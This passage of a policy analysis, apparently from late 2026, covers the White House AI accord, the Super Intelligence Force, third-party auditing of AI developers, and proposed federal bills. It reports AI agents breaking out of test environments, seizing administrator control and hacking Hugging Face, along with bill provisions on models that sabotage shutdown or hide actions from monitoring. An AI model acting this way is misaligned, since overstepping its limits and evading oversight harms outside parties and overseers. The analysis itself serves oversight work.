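The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who still advised Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

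Basu also mentions a New York Times report, published the same day, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That is a good reason to let auditors report directly to the board, since executives can ignore a team that answers only to them. But OpenAI's board already had a committee that could review safety decisions, so having such a committee doesn't guarantee that it will hear about a problem in time.

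### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing published by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but objected that nobody knew whether he could set safety standards or review models.

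The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That period would end on 12 February 2027. Under the charter, the Force is to address threats from AI while avoiding overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity and control of models, from the president's council of science advisers. As of September, that council was co-chaired by Sacks, a prominent opponent of regulation.

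But its members have sounded less satisfied with self-policing than Sacks did. In an interview on 12 October, Kupor suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that officials would not "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work".

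Clayton went further on incidents, citing a case involving Anthropic as a reason to consider making reports mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The article's title compares the Force to a police officer, but the Force has announced no powers of its own comparable to arrest. The closest powers belong to Ferguson's FTC, which can already compel companies to hand over documents.

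The first dates came on 3 December, when members of the Force met the six signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details from the White House's statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls |
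| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the Force set the deadline for auditors. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) says officials and companies set it together. Semafor's wording fits the accord better, since the companies joined voluntarily and could presumably miss a date without breaking any law. Public deadlines still help, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor.

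Companies were to hire their auditors up to a month before they had even minimum standards to be audited against. An auditor could spend January helping to write the standards, but it would then be examining its own work.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had already committed Anthropic to going beyond periodic audits by embedding outside evaluators, people from another organisation who work inside a developer while it builds and tests its models. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

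On 30 November Amodei proposed requiring this by law, with evaluators who have "employee-like access". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he said Anthropic had already taken many of the steps he outlined. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. The closest known arrangement is METR's inquiry at Anthropic, initially for eight weeks. METR and Redwood's visit to OpenAI was much shorter and preceded the pledge.

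Evaluators who work inside a company can catch problems while there is still time to act, which a later audit cannot do. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, for example, an embedded evaluator could have objected before the company's agents got back onto the internet. But the evaluator would have needed to see the alarm and have someone to report it to. If a contract lets an evaluator speak only to the managers who run the test, an objection may go no further than the staff's own warnings did.

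Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months also find it harder to write a damning report. American bank supervisors, who have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, know this problem well. Moving evaluators between companies would help, although each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

### Audits under state law

An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual audits from 2028, more than a year after the accord's deadline for hiring auditors. New York's RAISE Act takes effect earlier, on 1 January 2027, but relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, much as California's SB 53 does.

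Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models' abilities. Procedures for approving tests or handling alarms may change little in a year, but models change much faster, so a test of their abilities in January would be badly out of date by December. An annual audit would need to be combined with a test of each important new model.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. In its original form, SB 813 proposed letting the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits over harm, which would give them a reason to take part but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. If the certifier made a mistake, the victim might go uncompensated. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and letting people report them for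 misconduct. Registration would help customers identify an auditor, but it would not show whether the auditor can test a model's hacking ability.

In the autumn Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended a much stronger system. Independent evaluators would continuously oversee every major AI company, and the state could order a model shut down in an emergency, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The shutdown power matters because failing an audit needs to have a consequence. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but nobody outside the company has to be told if it doesn't.

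None of the recommendations was law when Wiblin wrote, shortly before the legislature's return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom, had promised to follow through on them. Wiblin, who supports the plan, thinks a court challenge is more likely to stop it than Congress is. Hashim and colleagues explain that two of the three main federal bills also rely on independent verifiers, while the third would use government evaluators.

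### What an auditor would need

To settle a company's disputed claim that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network, an auditor needs the model without its safeguards, since refusals would hide what it can do. If the company also claims that its safeguards are strong, the auditor needs the version sold to customers as well.

The auditor must also see the failed runs, because a company can make the same model look weak or strong by choosing which runs to show. If an attack works 5% of the time, a company that tries it 60 times has a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of at least one success to publicize. A company that tries it only five times has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of never succeeding, and can then truthfully report that its testers saw no successful attack. An auditor who knows how many times the company tried can tell the two cases apart.

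Testers need enough skill to draw out the model's full abilities and to run the test safely. A good reputation doesn't guarantee either, as Irregular's faulty test environments and the American testers' initial misjudgement of ChatGPT Agent showed. To check some claims, testers also need security clearance. An auditor without it could not learn whether a model is above the NSA's secret threshold, or examine the weaknesses in encryption that companies reported privately before the agency's warning in December.

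The auditor's pay must not depend on the verdict, even indirectly through the hope of being hired again. The auditor must also be free to publish its conclusions and to report that the company refused to show it something. METR and Redwood had only part of this freedom, because OpenAI could redact their report.

The table compares the accord and the proposal for embedded evaluators with AISI's existing tests, which are the best-established outside check, although they are not audits of a company.

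| Condition | White House accord | Embedded evaluators | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without safeguards | Not specified | Likely, if access is really "employee-like" | Yes, when the developer agrees |
| Failed runs as well as successes | Not specified | Likely, for the same reason | Yes for AISI's own runs |
| Skilled testers | No qualification required | Depends on the evaluator | Yes |
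| Security clearance | Not specified | Depends on the evaluator | Possible, as a government body |
| Pay independent of the verdict | Company hires the auditor | Depends on the contract | Yes, from public funds |
| Freedom to publish | Auditor reports to the board committee | Depends on the contract | Publishes its main results |

AISI comes closest to meeting the conditions, but a developer can refuse to give it a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. An auditor hired under the accord could meet all six if the company wrote a generous contract. But an auditor who read the company's policies, interviewed some staff and sent the board a confidential letter would also satisfy the accord.

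To check whether a risk is contained, an auditor also needs the company's monitoring records, as the summer's break-ins showed.

### The shortage of auditors

Few organisations can test a frontier model's hacking ability, and the accord gave six companies four weeks to hire one. The three investigators from METR and Redwood were already too few to read all of OpenAI's material themselves. Demand for such testing is also growing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

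Supporters of audits can answer that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so few audits would be needed at first. Established security firms and accountants could check access controls, logs and approval procedures, leaving the scarce specialists to test the models. A legal requirement would also give people a reason to become auditors. These arguments are good ones for 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, but not for the end of 2026. A company in a hurry would find it easiest to hire a firm that already works for it.

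### Who pays the auditor

That makes dependence on clients the most serious objection. On 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders to call for compulsory, independent audits. They argued that companies' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Financial auditors have also had conflicts of interest. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created a public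 board to inspect auditors' work.

The accord copies part of this with its board committee, but it doesn't require the committee to choose the auditor, and it doesn't stop an auditor from selling the company other services. A firm that builds a developer's test environments should not also certify that they are sealed. Free use of models, which METR and Redwood accepted from OpenAI, could become a similar problem if evaluators came to depend on it. Kupor's idea that the government could verify compliance would provide the missing inspection if the Force adopted it.

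Paying auditors differently can also make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its auditor. In the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund, and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

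AI developers could pay into a similar fund, with a regulator assigning the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified firms, and a smoke reading is much easier to recheck than a finding that a model cannot do something. The fund would still remove the auditor's fear of losing a client.

Clayton often compares AI with finance, where regulators and companies developed models of risk together. But financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules that apply to every listed company. AI auditors have no equivalent yet, so two honest auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it had passed.

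### Keeping dangerous details secret

Companies can reasonably worry that auditors will leak an unpatched flaw or a way around the safeguards. They may also fear that an auditor will give intruders a way into the model, as a vendor reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, as embedded evaluators would. They can also write two reports, a full one for the company and the government and a public one with the number of attempts, the success rate and the limits of the test. Attackers learn little from a success rate. The public report should also list the requests for access that the company refused, since a company can plead secrecy to hide a bad result as well as to keep a real flaw from attackers.

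## November and December 2026: the bills before Congress

A company can withhold important records even from an auditor it hires, and only a law can give outsiders the right to see them. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several such laws. The proposals differ on whether officials could block a model's release and whether the rules would cover models that a company uses only internally.

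### After the midterm elections

The November elections made a federal law more likely, though still difficult to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the next House, against 173 Republicans, and a Democratic majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January. Trump, who opposes binding rules, can veto any bill it passes.

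A contested bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republicans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin says he thinks this is probably achievable, and names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have already pushed for action. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the bill would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. Wiblin expects that supporters could win that many votes only by weakening the rules until they did little good.

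He is more hopeful about narrow measures, such as incident reporting and shutdown powers, and about adding AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. Trump could veto such a bill too, but he would lose everything else in it.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result is limited evidence of what voters want on AI security. Someone angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on whether the NSA should test models. Democrats disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction,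 according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

At the end of November, none of the bills had reached a vote in either chamber. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January must start again in the next one. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants his shutdown bill passed before the January deadline. His colleagues elected him chair of the House Democratic caucus on 18 November, so he will have more influence over the agenda if the bill has to wait for the next Congress.

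### What the bills would do

The American AI Security Act comes closest to the drug-style approval that the White House considered in May. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that a developer would have to give the NSA any covered model, or substantially modified version of one, before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

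The developer could then generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This is a form of licensing in which the deadline protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an overworked agency ran late.

Lieu's bill deals with models that have already gone wrong. He introduced it in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and said the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to cut off users and shut a model down. The secretary of homeland security could order a company to do so after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its actions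 from monitoring or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, as well as unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. No answer within five days would count as a refusal, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The bill would not have authorised the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, because its list of incidents does not include a user getting past a model's safeguards.

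The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would have developers write their own safety frameworks, as in California, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The largest developers would also have to hire a private verifier licensed by the department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough and report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. By contrast, an auditor under the White House accord checks only that a company's controls work as the company intended.

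Under the verifier's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, since they would have to weigh the value of faster medical research, for example, against the chance of a disastrous cyberattack.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the bill would give the commerce secretary emergency power to restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would stop agencies from improvising emergency powers, though they might still act on other grounds, such as a foreign military's interest in the model.

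The SAFE AI Act was still only an outline when Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced it on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give officials emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Maloy said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the wording. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same short name.)

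Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the act would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to license other advanced models. Companies would need the department's approval both to develop such a model and to deploy it. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has also proposed licensing, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her plan as a framework that she has not introduced as a bill.

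| Bill | Models covered | Who examines them, and when | Power to stop a model | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Foundation models, as the Commerce Department defines them | NSA, for 30 to 60 days before release | Before release, unless the government misses its deadline | Not in MeriTalk's summary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Models that took over $100 million of computing to develop, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them | No examination before release | After an incident | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order |
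| FRONTIER Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Licensed private verifiers for the largest developers, at least every six months | For up to 90 days at a time, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Outside evaluators | In an emergency | Civil penalties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and certain other advanced models | A new federal department, before release | Before development and before release | Up to 20 years in prison |

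### State laws and starting dates

The bills differ on state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

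Trahan has since changed her mind, and on 19 November she published a summary of a revised version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A week later there was still no text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and cover AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

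The SAFE AI Act would also let states adopt stricter rules, and Lieu's bill has no clause overriding state AI safety laws. MeriTalk's account of Gottheimer's bill does not mention such laws.

Republican votes may depend on whether a bill preempts state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Anthropic's own draft bill would also override some state laws, but it would give the government less power than the Senate draft. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and could do so only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026).

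ARI and its allies had told senators in September not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The FRONTIER Act's starting dates are another reason for caution. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If it licensed the first one that day, the largest developers would have until 28 August 2028 to hire one. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete would grow about 14-fold between March 2027 and that deadline. If the law overrode state rules on the day it passed, there could be less oversight in the meantime than with no federal law.

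The Kill Switch Act would start sooner, with rules due 90 days after it became law. Reviews under the American AI Security Act depend on Commerce Department regulations and could not begin until officials had decided which models to cover.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each bill

Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test in July. One was a research model never meant for release, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale.

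Gottheimer's bill would not have covered the research model, because a release triggers the review and that model was never going to be released. The NSA would have examined Sol before it went on sale and might have warned how good it was at hacking. But the agency would have been studying the model, not OpenAI's test environment, where the failure occurred.

Lieu introduced his bill two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. That may explain why the bill fits the case so badly. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill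 does not attach that condition to "other structured testing", so OpenAI would probably have the stronger argument.

The bill's definition of a covered company is another obstacle. The company must offer "such technology" to others and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means each model separately, the research model is exempt, and so is any model in its first year on sale, including Sol. If it means all of a company's large models together, OpenAI is covered and so is the research model. The second reading makes more sense, and the secretary could confirm it in the yearly update of definitions that the bill requires.

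Even then, Lieu's bill would have changed little in July. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident well within the bill's 15-day reporting limit, and it stopped using the research model without being ordered to.

The FRONTIER Act would have done more. It counts "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident even if no one is hurt, and it applies to models that a company uses only internally. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post by a self-described non-lawyer, interprets "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. The bill does not define the phrase, but Erin Houchin, one of its Republican supporters, called the break-out "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a press release from Rep. Trahan's office.

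On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of learning facts that made it reasonable to believe a loss of control had occurred. Its responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system, so a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had first reported on 21 July, it would have been 13 days late and could have owed up to $13 million. Because the deadline runs from when the company learns the facts, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its leaders had not understood the significance of what their staff had found.

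Still, an official would have had only three days to read a report and persuade OpenAI to stop. To force a halt, the commerce secretary would have had to find an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Agents with hacking skills loose on the internet might have met that standard on 8 July, but it would have been a bold finding.

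When Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act, she mentioned models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems." The bill is presumably meant to cover such cases, but whether it does will depend on its wording on testing.

The Sanders-Casar bill could have applied earliest, before OpenAI built the research model. Crowell & Moring report that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to access secured systems without authorisation. But almost any model useful for testing a company's defences can do that to some degree, and a developer may not know how well until it has built and tested the model.

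A review would cover a case like this one only if it started before a company used the model internally. ARI's coalition asked for examinations before both internal and external use. On 30 November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams.

### The argument for mandatory review

Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace a compulsory government review. His case depends on the claims that voluntary testing fails when it is most needed, that the government can test models well and quickly, that a delay does less harm than a bad release, and that foreign rivals will not gain from the delay.

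Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can refuse testing just when it has the most to hide. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI in September, which shows how easily access can end. The year's record in the United States does not fit this argument very well, because the leading developers had agreed to let CAISI test their models, and the worst incidents happened during companies' own tests, which a review before release would not have covered. But the developers cooperated after watching the government shut down Anthropic's newest models in a day, so their behaviour that summer is poor evidence of what they would do if they felt free to refuse. A law would also bind a new developer that had never signed an agreement.

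The government's ability to test is more doubtful. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace official reviews. The NSA has the clearances and probably knows more about attacking networks than any private evaluator. But its testers could miss a danger, as CAISI's at first did with ChatGPT Agent, and 30 days would leave little time to retest.

If developers submitted 24 models and major updates a year and each review occupied one team for 30 days, the NSA would need two teams working without a break, or four if every review took the full 60 days. Companies often release competing models within days of each other, so the agency would need more teams to meet its deadlines. Funding for such work is limited. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, only about 3% more than the year before, although that agency would have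 to run Lieu's shutdown system.

The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, would rather let licensed private verifiers compete. It expects developers to avoid slow or incompetent verifiers, and verifiers to stay rigorous for fear of losing their licences. It also wants the government to keep its own strong measurement centre. Competition should make reviews faster, but developers could look for a lenient verifier. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, but that might not become clear until after an accident.

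Let p be the chance that an unreviewed release causes serious harm, q the chance that a review would prevent it, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of the delay. The review is worth the delay if p × q × H is greater than C. Suppose a month's delay costs $100 million and a review would prevent the harm half the time. If the harm would cost $1 billion, the review is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. If it would cost $10 billion, p only has to be above 2%.

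Nobody knows p, and it would differ greatly between models, which favours reviewing only the few most capable ones. Opponents can add that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June, so a power to shut models down might prevent much of the harm without delaying every release. This is a good argument for a hosted model whose misuse someone notices quickly, but it fails for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, and for an attacker who needs only one afternoon. Delay also harms defenders, who have to wait for the model too, and C can easily leave this out. The NSA could reduce that harm by letting hospitals, banks and software makers use the model during the review.

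The argument about foreign rivals has the most influence in the White House. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that when Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed an earlier testing bill, the administration was warning that heavy regulation could slow innovation and help China compete. In July, AISI estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. A two-month delay would use up 29% to 50% of that lead.

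This assumes that delaying a release also delays the research behind the next model. Under Gottheimer's bill, a company could keep training its next model while the NSA examined the current one. Customers would get each model up to two months later, but the delays would not accumulate. The delays could accumulate under the Sanders-Casar bill, because a company would need permission to develop each model. If it waited two months for permission on each of four models, it would fall eight months behind, which is more than the whole lead.

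Amodei rejects a complete pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, but he said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a leading developer can voluntarily delay training that long, a 30-day wait before release is unlikely to decide the contest with China. However, Anthropic chose when to wait, and a month's delay might hurt a company much more if a rival had just launched a model.

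A review would also not cover Chinese open-weight models, and customers tired of waiting for American ones could switch to them. Gottheimer's separate bill would keep such models off government devices, but private companies could still use them.
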